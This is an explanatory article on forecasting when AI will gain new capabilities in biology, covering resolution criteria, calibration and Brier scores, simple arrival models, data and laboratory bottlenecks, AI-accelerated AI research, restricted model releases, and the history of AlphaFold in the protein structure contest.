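# Forecasting when AI will gain new capabilities in biology

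## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasting AI capabilities in biology means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the life sciences and when, usually a few years ahead. The tasks range from explaining why a student's experiment failed to predicting a protein's shape or running a laboratory with few people. Forecasters use test scores, surveys, historical cases and trials with volunteers. Their readers include research funders, laboratories, AI companies and government agencies. Much of the disagreement among forecasters starts before they choose a method, because "AI" can refer to systems that have little in common and "AI can do it" can refer to events that may be years apart.

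### Three kinds of system

A language model is an AI system trained mainly on text. It can answer questions, write code, and act as an agent, planning a series of steps and carrying them out with software tools. A biologist might give an agent a table of gene-activity measurements from mouse tissue and ask, in plain English, for an analysis. Biomni, an agent from Stanford University, does this kind of work.

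A biodesign tool learns from biological data instead, and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other molecules. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaFold to show how the two kinds of system differ. An agent that combines existing software can predict the shape of an unstudied protein only if its tools include AlphaFold or a similar model. Once it has the shape, it can do much of the follow-up work, such as comparing the protein with known ones and planning experiments.

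In automated science, AI systems plan experiments, have software or laboratory robots run them, and use the results to choose the next ones. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it searched for better mixtures to produce a harmless fluorescent protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* lists three limits: the results came from a single protein, only six of twelve further proteins were detected in a follow-up test, and people still had to handle the reagents and supervise the work.

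These systems depend on different inputs. Language models improve with more text and computing power, and developers can buy computing power. Biological data are scarcer than text. Cai and colleagues report that ESM3, one of the largest protein models, learned from about 771 billion tokens (the small units into which a model breaks its input), while the language model Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion, roughly twenty times as many. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two sorts of token do not carry the same amount of information. Text also records language directly, whereas biological data are indirect measurements and cover only what instruments can detect and what researchers chose to study. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures on which AlphaFold draws, took half a century of laboratory work to grow from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000 today.

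The importance of the data shortage is disputed. Teran interviewed 21 experts in late 2025 for *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which describes data collection as a rate-limiting step. But some of those experts thought the necessary data already existed and only a smarter system was missing.

Automated science needs physical machines. Teran found that laboratory robots were still not widespread, and that even advanced laboratories usually needed a human operator to help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that robots, unlike chatbots, need control signals without delay, constant sensor readings and instant safety cut-offs. According to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), biology therefore has isolated areas of higher autonomy, with weak standardisation across automated laboratories.

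A growth rate for one kind of system does not carry over to another. Doubling computing power does not double the number of measured proteins, nor does it add robots. When an agent calls a biodesign tool and sends the design to a robot, the slowest-growing input may well limit overall progress.

### Five events behind one phrase

Take the claim that AI can troubleshoot experiments, that is, work out why an experiment failed and what to change. It could refer to any of these events:

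- A system passes a test. Its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, crosses some line, often the average score of human experts.
- A system can do the task. Its advice works on a real experiment.
- The system is released, and people outside the company can use it.
- People succeed with it. They get further than they would with other resources such as the internet, a difference that researchers call uplift.
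- The world changes. Research becomes faster or cheaper, or a risk grows, on a scale that shows in statistics.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a coarser division into capability, deployment and social transformation. It points out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

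For troubleshooting, the test came first, and even the test has more than one date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a set of open-ended questions about common problems in experimental work. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that the institute tested did so, the best by almost 90% in relative terms. When the questions included photographs of the kind a confused novice might take, models stayed far behind until mid-2025. The same skill in two formats thus passed its test a year apart. (Models have also overtaken experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a separate benchmark.)

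On 16 December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* provided evidence that a model could do something like the task in a real lab. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard, harmless method for copying DNA, scientists carried them out by hand, and GPT-5 used the results to propose further changes. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. The original method already worked, however, so this was not a test of repairing a broken one. It was also a single project, with gains that OpenAI describes as specific to its set-up, so the result doesn't show how often such advice fails.

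The date of release depends on which users are counted. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind, a language model for the life sciences, and tested it on predicting how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the outcome. It scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the company's general model GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. In April 2026, only qualified customers in the United States could use the first version, according to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Full availability to eligible organisations worldwide followed on 11 September, but hobbyists without an organisation still have no access.

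It is less clear whether people succeed with such help. The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies completed hard tasks in the wet lab (work done by hand with biological materials) when they had a language model, and that those who used it more did better, though abler or keener novices may have used it more. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a controlled trial by the research group Active Site, which found that mid-2025 models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all its core tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, offers a plausible reason, which is that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard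 to write down. The trial's models also predate the GPT-5 experiment, so the events need not happen in the order listed.

Nobody can yet say when AI will change biological research in practice, and test scores do not provide a date. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents 750 expert-written research tasks, of which GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1%, and cautions that even a strong score would not directly measure the effect on research. Historical evidence on how long new technology takes to have an effect varies widely. Sarma and colleagues cite work on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four decades. They also note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, though such rapid adoption does not by itself mean faster discovery.

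### Making a claim checkable

A checkable forecast needs a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true. It also needs a probability, or a range if the question asks for a number or a year.

Vague wording causes trouble even when both sides act in good faith. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. As *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts, when the deadline approached it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question is not ready if a clairvoyant would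 still have to ask what it meant.

"AI will soon design organisms" fails at nearly every word. Teran describes how the team behind Evo, a biodesign tool for genomes, used it to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which were viable. Has the claim already come true? That depends on whether a virus is an organism, and on how much credit goes to the researchers who gave the tool extra training and filtered its output. A resolvable version might read:

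*Before 1 January 2030, will a peer-reviewed journal publish a report of a bacterium that grows and divides in the laboratory and whose complete genome sequence an AI model generated?*

The detailed rules must also cover edge cases. Viruses do not count. Researchers may choose among the model's outputs but may change no more than 1% of the sequence by hand. The genome must differ by at least 5% from every genome in the public databases, which rules out near-copies of natural genomes. A paper retracted before the deadline does not count, and three named biologists settle disputes. With these rules, a forecaster can give a probability, such as 15%, that can later be scored for accuracy.

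Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a test score depends on the test and how it is run, as well as on the model. A forecasting question such as "will a model reach 80%?" should therefore specify the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model may use, and the grading method.

Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to choose concrete criteria, which are usually narrower than the idea people care about and therefore easier to meet. Dates from such platforms are probably too early for the broader idea. Metaculus advises breaking a big claim into several testable ones, which helps, but someone must still judge what the answers together imply about the big claim.

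### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

When a group answers a question, analysts usually report the median forecast, which has half the answers above it and half below. The interquartile range shows how much the forecasters disagree, which the median does not. A quarter of the answers lie below this range and a quarter above, and it can be very wide. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

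One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was good, because an event with a 70% chance of happening still fails to happen three times in ten. The test is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Telling a true rate of 70% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence requires about 80 to 100 such forecasts whose outcomes are known, and few people have made that many about AI in biology.

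Calibration is also not enough. Someone who knows that 30% of such questions usually resolve "yes", and answers 30% every time, will be well calibrated and of little use. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards forecasters for separating likely from unlikely events as well. For each question, take the forecast f as a number between 0 and 1 and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap over N questions:

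B = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are three imaginary forecasters on four questions, with the squared gap in brackets:

| Outcome | Careful | Always 50% | Always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 80% (0.04) | 50% (0.25) | 100% (0) |
| Did not happen | 30% (0.09) | 50% (0.25) | 0% (0) |
| Did not happen | 10% (0.01) | 50% (0.25) | 0% (0) |
| Happened | 60% (0.16) | 50% (0.25) | 0% (1) |
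| Brier score | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who is always certain and gets three out of four questions right scores no better than one who answers 50% to every question, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The rule also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is due to luck, and no forecaster can remove it. The first is smallest when f equals p, so overstating or understating the chance makes the expected score worse.

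The Brier score does little to separate good forecasts from bad ones when the event is rare, as many disasters are. Suppose a kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always answers 1% will average 0.0099 in the long run. One who always answers zero will average 0.0100, which is only slightly worse, even though that forecaster has called the accident impossible.

Researchers use scores of this kind to identify superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions, but they doubt that this skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion,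 and those questions will not resolve soon enough to show who was right.

### Who uses the forecasts

A research funder has to decide whether to pay for five years of data collection or wait for models that may need less data. A laboratory director has to decide whether to buy robots now. AI companies have promised stricter safeguards once their models gain certain dangerous capabilities, and they need the safeguards ready beforehand. Biosecurity agencies, which work to prevent the accidental or deliberate spread of disease, have to hire testers and write rules on a government timetable.

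An error of two years is large for all of them. *FrontierScience*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, in November 2023, well below the expert level of 70%. Two years later GPT-5.2 scored 92%. An agency that planned in 2023 for the same progress by 2027 would have been ready two years after the models arrived.

Forecasting a capability too early also does harm. A director who buys robots two years early may find them out of date before the software can use them properly. For most laboratories that is a smaller loss than a missing safeguard would be for a biosecurity agency, so the agency might sensibly plan for the early end of a forecast's range and the laboratory for the middle.

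Even a well-calibrated probability may not help people decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives little indication of whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give a probability on the assumption that something else has happened. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of a working AI-designed bacterium by 2030 if a funder doubles its spending on genome data, and the chance if it does not.

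## Why the timing of breakthroughs is uncertain

A forecaster who gives a 15% chance of an AI-designed bacterium by 2030 is relying on some model of how such advances happen, even if it is rough and unwritten. The forecast can miss through bad luck, since unlikely events sometimes happen even when the model is right. It can also miss because the model is wrong, which more careful arithmetic would not fix.

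### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows from long records what share will, and so can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight called this risk. He reserved the word uncertainty for cases too unlike earlier ones for anyone to work out the odds, such as whether a new kind of business will make a profit.

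Deep uncertainty is a later and more specific idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term planning, define it as a state in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these things:

- the right model of how the main forces interact
- the probabilities to put into that model
- how to value the possible outcomes

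A hospital planning for tonight's emergency admissions faces only ordinary uncertainty. Its staff do not know how many patients will be admitted, but they agree on a statistical model and can estimate the probabilities from years of records.

Forecasters disagree about what drives AI progress in biology, how likely different outcomes are, and how to value those outcomes. Some researchers expect biology to follow language models, which have improved predictably with computing power, while others expect the speed of progress to depend on the supply of measurements. Nobody has a long record of similar events from which to estimate probabilities. Even people who agree on every date can disagree about values. For example, Teran describes a debate about whether developers should release their models openly, which gives more scientists access but leaves safeguards that probably would not prevent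 misuse.

Lempert and colleagues were considering horizons of several decades, over which forces quite unlike today's may come to dominate. In a fast-changing field, this can happen within a few years. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that predictions made in such conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Some planning methods do not need a best-estimate forecast, such as the one in Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. A simple probability model is still useful because it shows how much a single unknown number can change the result.

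### The simplest arrival model

Suppose that an advance has the same chance of arriving in every month, as long as it has not arrived yet. The hazard rate h is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval of length d, the chance of no arrival is about 1 − hd. Multiplying this over all the short intervals in t years gives exp(−ht), so the chance that the advance has arrived by then is

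P(by t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

If h is 0.25 a year, the average wait is 1/h, or four years, but the advance has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within five months and a one-in-ten chance of taking more than nine years. So even a forecaster who knows both the model and the rate cannot predict the year in which the advance will arrive.

Usually the rate is unknown too. Suppose that h is either 0.05 or 0.8 a year, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely.

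| | Slow rate (0.05) | Fast rate (0.8) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 50% | 50% | |
| Chance of arrival within three years | 14% | 91% | 52% |
| Weight after two years without arrival | 82% | 18% | |
| Chance of arrival in the next three years | 14% | 91% | 28% |

The forecaster has to average the probabilities that the two rates give, not the rates themselves. Putting the average rate, 0.425, into the formula gives a three-year chance of 72%, which is far too high. The curve flattens as h grows, so the fast rate raises the chance only from 72% to 91%, while the slow rate lowers it to 14%. The combined forecast has a median of about 2.6 years, but its middle 80% runs from three months to 32 years.

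The bottom half of the table shows how the forecast changes after two years without the capability arriving. Two such years had a 90% chance under the slow rate and only a 20% chance under the fast rate. Multiplying each rate's starting weight by its probability, then rescaling so that the weights add up to one, gives the slow rate a weight of 82%. The chance of arrival in the next three years falls from 52% to 28% solely because two years have passed without it.

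The model leaves out rising effort. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year because funding, computing power and the number of researchers all grow, the chance of a breakthrough within three years is 64%, compared with 26% if the rate stays at 0.1. Two years without a breakthrough now raise the forecast instead of lowering it, because the rate has reached 0.4 and is still doubling, which makes the chance for the following three years 98%. Whether a long wait should lower or raise a forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster is mainly unsure about the value of a steady rate or confident that the rate is rising. The wait itself does little to show whether the rate is steady or rising.

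One advance can change how soon another happens, as when a new measuring instrument produces the data for a new biodesign tool. A forecast that treats each advance as a separate event leaves out this effect.

### Chains of steps

Many advances need several things to go right. One example is the "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a living cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Suppose a useful one needs enough measurements of cells, a learning method that can handle gaps in the data, affordable computing, and laboratories fast enough to test the predictions. If each is 80% likely to be in place by 2030, and the four are independent, the chance that all of them will be is about 41%.

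If the four are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If they succeed or fail together, it is 80%. In the least favourable case, where no two fail at once, the four 20% chances of failure add up to 80% and leave a 20% chance of success. The same four estimates are therefore compatible with any chance of success from 20% to 80%.

The steps towards a breakthrough often share causes, which makes them more likely to succeed or fail together. Say four steps are needed, and there is a 70% chance of a large public programme that would raise each step's chance of success to 95%. Without the programme, each step has a 45% chance. Each step is then 80% likely overall, and the chance of all four succeeding is 58%. That chance would be 41% if the steps were independent and 80% if they always succeeded or failed together.

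Forecasters can err in either direction when they multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps. If each step's 80% probability already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, multiplying gives the right answer even when the steps depend on one another. Otherwise, multiplying ignores the causes they share. Adding steps also lowers the result. Ten independent steps at 80% give 11%, so a sufficiently detailed list can make almost anything look improbable. A chain also describes only one route. If there are two independent routes, each with a 41% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

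### Scarce data or better algorithms

The slow and fast rates above could reflect two opinions about whether existing biological data are sufficient. Some experts insisted that current data are too messy and incomplete for AI to make great leaps. If so, progress depends on funding and instruments for new measurements, and outsiders can watch the data sets grow. Others told Teran that only a smarter system was missing, in which case a better algorithm could produce an advance at almost any time, with little warning.

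There is good evidence that the data are messy. Teran reports that laboratories use different organisms, conditions and measuring methods, and often document them poorly. Many data sets also contain batch effects, which are differences caused by the day or the machine rather than the biology. The number of measurements can also be misleading. Cai and colleagues point out that many protein sequences are near-duplicates from closely related species, and that a few well-studied branches of life supply a large share of the sequences. When a protein model rates a sequence as plausible, the rating partly reflects how often researchers have sampled that protein's relatives.

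Better methods have extracted more information from existing data. SaProt, a protein model, pairs each amino acid with information about the protein's local shape. GPN-MSA, a DNA model, compares a stretch of DNA with the matching stretches in 100 vertebrate species, and predicts harmful mutations better than models that read one sequence alone. Cai and colleagues conclude that such improvements have helped models handle unfamiliar sequences and species more than increases in size have. The computing power needed for a given capability can also fall. Teran notes that Boltz-1, an open-source rival to AlphaFold 3, appeared six months later with comparable abilities and took a quarter as much computing power to train.

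Both opinions may be right about different problems. Protein sequences are plentiful, but measurements of how cells respond to genetic changes, or of where cells are located in a tissue, are still comparatively few. An algorithm cannot recover a pattern that nobody has measured, so a forecaster could reasonably put more weight on the fast rate for a protein task than for a virtual cell.

Some of the relevant data are also private. In spring 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, followed up Teran's work with its *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, which describes a shift towards proprietary data sets. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, announced a system with large performance gains, which it attributed to data and methods it has not made public. Boltz agreed to train models on the drug company Pfizer's private data. Outsiders who track only public databases may conclude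 that a capability is years away when a company already has what it needs to develop it.

### Weak generalisation

A model generalises if it makes useful predictions for cases unlike those in its training data. Some biodesign tools have done this well. According to Cai and colleagues, ESM3 produced a fluorescent protein distant from any known natural one, and a model called UCE can compare cells from species that were not in its training data.

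AI models have performed poorly on other biological problems. When researchers tested large models on predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, very simple methods, such as a linear formula or the average response in the training data, matched or beat them. AlphaFold2, the 2021 version of AlphaFold, largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation disrupts a protein's structure. Enformer, which predicts gene activity from DNA, works well across the genome but often gets the direction of differences between people wrong. Cai and colleagues suggest that one reason is that training rewards these models for learning what tends to occur together rather than what causes what.

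The models' poor record is partly due to how researchers score them. Common measures give high scores for predicting an average response. When one study corrected for this by comparing models with both an uninformative guess and a known good result, several of the large models did beat the simple ones. Bad measurement can also make a model look better than it is. BioReason, which combines a language model with a model of DNA, was 80% accurate at deciding whether a mutation causes disease, compared with 49% for the language model alone. But in a separate experiment, BioReason remained as accurate after researchers shuffled its biological inputs, so the DNA may have contributed less to the improvement than it appears.

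So far, larger protein models have not consistently predicted the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. Cai and colleagues consider the history of language models a useful comparison for biology but not a reliable forecast. General models may also be the wrong ones for forecasters to watch. NTI cites a November 2025 benchmarking study in which general DNA models predicted gene activity less well than specialised ones, although further training on the specific task might close the gap.

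Success on familiar cases is therefore a poor guide to when success on unfamiliar ones will follow. A bacterial genome that differs by 5% from every known genome may come much sooner than one that differs by 30%, and no one knows how the difficulty grows between 5% and 30%. Teran expects extrapolation beyond the training data to remain a constraint two to five years ahead. She adds that models built on physical principles might get around it by designing enzymes with new functions that the training data alone would not suggest.

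### Slow experiments

Predictions about living cells have to be tested in living cells, and how fast cells grow limits how fast those tests can run. Suppose a project needs three months of reading, planning and analysis and nine months of experiments. If AI does the desk work ten times as fast, the project shrinks from 12 months to 9.3, a saving of less than a quarter. If AI also chooses experiments so well that half of them become unnecessary, the total falls to 4.8 months. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on needing fewer experiments or running them faster.

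Forecasters disagree about how soon AI models will reduce the need for laboratory testing and how soon laboratories will be automated. Teran expects the next protein and genome models to reduce the amount of testing, and reports that some facilities can already make and test hundreds of thousands of AI-generated molecules a week. The later NTI scan is more cautious. Its experts said that remote-controlled laboratories could automate particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher performs, and it calls the gap between computation and physical work a significant constraint. These findings are compatible, because testing one type of molecule quickly is much easier to automate than biological research in general.

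If automated science becomes common, its experiments would also produce new training data. NTI expects continuous cycles of design, testing and retraining within two to five years, and thinks the gains could compound quickly and be hard to anticipate. In the arrival model, the hazard rate would then start to rise at an unknown date.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A faster change may come from AI companies themselves. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, past rates of progress will understate future ones. In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues describe three expectations:

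- Progress speeds up gradually, with visible effects at each stage.
- Several years of progress take place within months, perhaps inside a company before outsiders notice.
- Shortages of hardware, data or new ideas hold progress back however much AI helps.

They wrote that the most informative evidence, such as internal productivity figures, belonged to the companies.

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since examined some of that evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the company that develops the Claude language models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the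 use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. The figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

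METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check all of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, having access to measurements is clearly better than asking staff for their impressions. Sarma and colleagues recount that in a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed that it had made them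 20% faster.

The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Breakthroughs are also hard to date after they happen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

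The effect on a biology forecast depends on the system. Suppose a language model would take four years at the old pace to reach some level of skill at planning experiments. It would take about three years at 1.3 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and sixteen months at three times the pace. This calculation makes sense for skills that developers can test on a computer with clear right answers, and most of METR's evidence concerns such skills. It makes much less sense for a biodesign tool whose improvement depends on new measurements, unless faster AI research produces the better algorithm that some of Teran's experts hope for.

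### Capabilities out of public view

An advance can also happen without the public being able to use it or even knowing about it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to vetted cybersecurity partners. NTI describes this as the first such decision by a major AI company since OpenAI briefly held back GPT-2 in 2019. Mythos was most striking for its ability to find software flaws, but the restriction also kept it from biologists. On BioMysteryBench, a benchmark for analyzing biological data, it solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts could not solve.

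OpenAI likewise limited access to GPT-Rosalind. NTI reports that GPT-Rosalind outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of biological research. In both cases, outsiders could at least read the test scores. The AI drug design companies Isomorphic Labs and Nabla give outsiders no access to their latest models, so independent researchers cannot test them.

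The date of release depends partly on policy and security. The White House called on Anthropic not to release Mythos more widely, and reports of unauthorised access appeared within days of the announcement. A forecaster who had predicted the technology perfectly could still have been wrong about when a university laboratory could use it.

Secret advances also make a lack of announcements weaker evidence that progress is slow. In the earlier example, the slow rate had an 82% probability after two years without an arrival, assuming everyone would notice one. If companies instead keep half of such advances secret for at least two years, then after two years without an announcement the slow rate has only a 61% probability, and there is a 29% chance that the capability already exists.

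Unreleased models' scores rule out the view that progress in AI research jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for that view.

### Gaps in the forecasting methods

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. Many of the gaps they found also matter for biology, to varying degrees.

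The lack of resolved forecasts is the least important gap. General intelligence would arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can yet score the people who predict it. An analysis of 95 past predictions about AI found that expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. In biology, forecasters can learn from many smaller events, such as benchmark results and laboratory trials, that resolve within a year or two. But forecasters who predict next year's test scores well may not do as well on questions such as when a virtual cell will work.

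Benchmarks are a serious problem in both AI and biology. Scores reach the ceiling within a few years, and the test questions may have been in the models' training data. Biology tests have a similar overlap, because a test protein or RNA molecule often has close relatives in the training data. According to Cai and colleagues, most of 21 specialised models did no better than a basic method when researchers removed closely related sequences from one test of RNA structure. In another case, the same databases had influenced both the models and the answers used to score them.

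The review also found few independent forecasting models and little checking of the influential ones. Testing is better in some areas of biology. Protein structure prediction has had blind assessments, in which the organisers withhold the answers, and AlphaFold showed its accuracy in one of them. But developers designed most of the tests for their own models that predict gene activity from DNA, and models of bulk tissue samples have no dedicated benchmark.

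Sarma and colleagues rate some signals as more robust than others, meaning more consistent and independent, but a robust signal does not necessarily predict a date. They give high ratings to trends in computing power and investment, and to the general shift towards earlier forecasts of general intelligence. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, the observed link between a model's performance and its data and computing power, and a low rating to specific dates. The order should probably change for biology, because computing power matters less where measurements are scarce, and growth in the relevant data sets may be a better signal.

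Another objection in the review is that general intelligence may not be a single threshold, because AI can be expert at one task and fail at a simpler one. This applies fully to biology, where AI's performance on troubleshooting questions with photographs has lagged behind its performance on written ones.

Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and became a target that the industry planned around. In biology, a forecast that data will be the bottleneck may lead a funder to pay for more data, and so remove the bottleneck. A forecast of danger may lead a company to restrict a model. If the restriction prevents the harm, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

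## What past breakthroughs in biology show

A forecaster who needs a hazard rate for some advance in biology can look at how long similar advances took. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. Biodesign tools have only a short history, with one famous breakthrough, a few smaller successes, and several hoped-for advances that AI has delivered slowly or not at all.

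### The protein structure contest

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. Measuring a protein's shape in a laboratory can take years, so scientists spent half a century trying to compute it from the amino acid sequence. By the early 1990s several groups were reporting success, but some had apparently tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has yet released. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the shapes measured in the laboratory without knowing which team sent which prediction.

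Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain the main score, GDT_TS. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one and counts how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If a prediction places 40% of amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 70. Random guesses score about 20. At 50, the overall shape is roughly right. Above 80, more and more of the details are right too, and above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a structure determined in a laboratory.

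Early results were poor, and in 1997 the New York Times ran its report under the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Scores rose for a few years, then barely moved from 2002 until the mid-2010s, when researchers found a better way to use evolutionary data. Amino acids that touch each other in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so a program that compares many related sequences can infer which parts of the chain are close together. From about 2016, researchers used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to extract far more information from these patterns.

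The best scores for predicting the structures of the hardest proteins in CASP rose from around 40 in 2016 to over 60 in 2018. These proteins have no relative of known structure to serve as a template. The contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, call the progress dramatic in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019). DeepMind first entered in 2018 and came first on the hard proteins with AlphaFold, although it made the best prediction in only about a third of cases.

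Two years later, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next-best entries stayed below 60. CASP announced that AI had solved the problem. Before the organisers revealed the team's identity, one assessor had remarked that the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's group could check using a receptor protein whose structure was still unknown, so there was no answer to copy. The group had been unable to interpret its laboratory data on the protein for almost ten years, but readily solved the structure with AlphaFold2's prediction.

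### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds such models, made an unusually clear public forecast. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) calculated that progress at the 2018 contest was about 1.8 times the recent rate. If the faster trend continued, the average score on hard proteins might reach about 85 in four years, but AlQuraishi saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) put the same milestone about five years away.

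Getting the details right seemed much more distant. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. The 2018 post did not include that estimate, so it rests on his memory, but others had similar expectations. A doctoral student writing on Blopig, a blog by Oxford researchers, had chosen structure prediction as a thesis topic, believing it needed several more years of work.

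A forecaster using only the scores might have done better. If the score on the hardest proteins was 60 in 2018, up 20 points from 2016, and that gain was 1.8 times the normal one, then the normal gain was about 11 points per contest.

| Assumption after 2018 | Score in 2020 | Score in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The standstill returns | 60 | 60 |
| The normal gain resumes | 71 | 82 |
| The jump of 2018 repeats | 80 | 100 |

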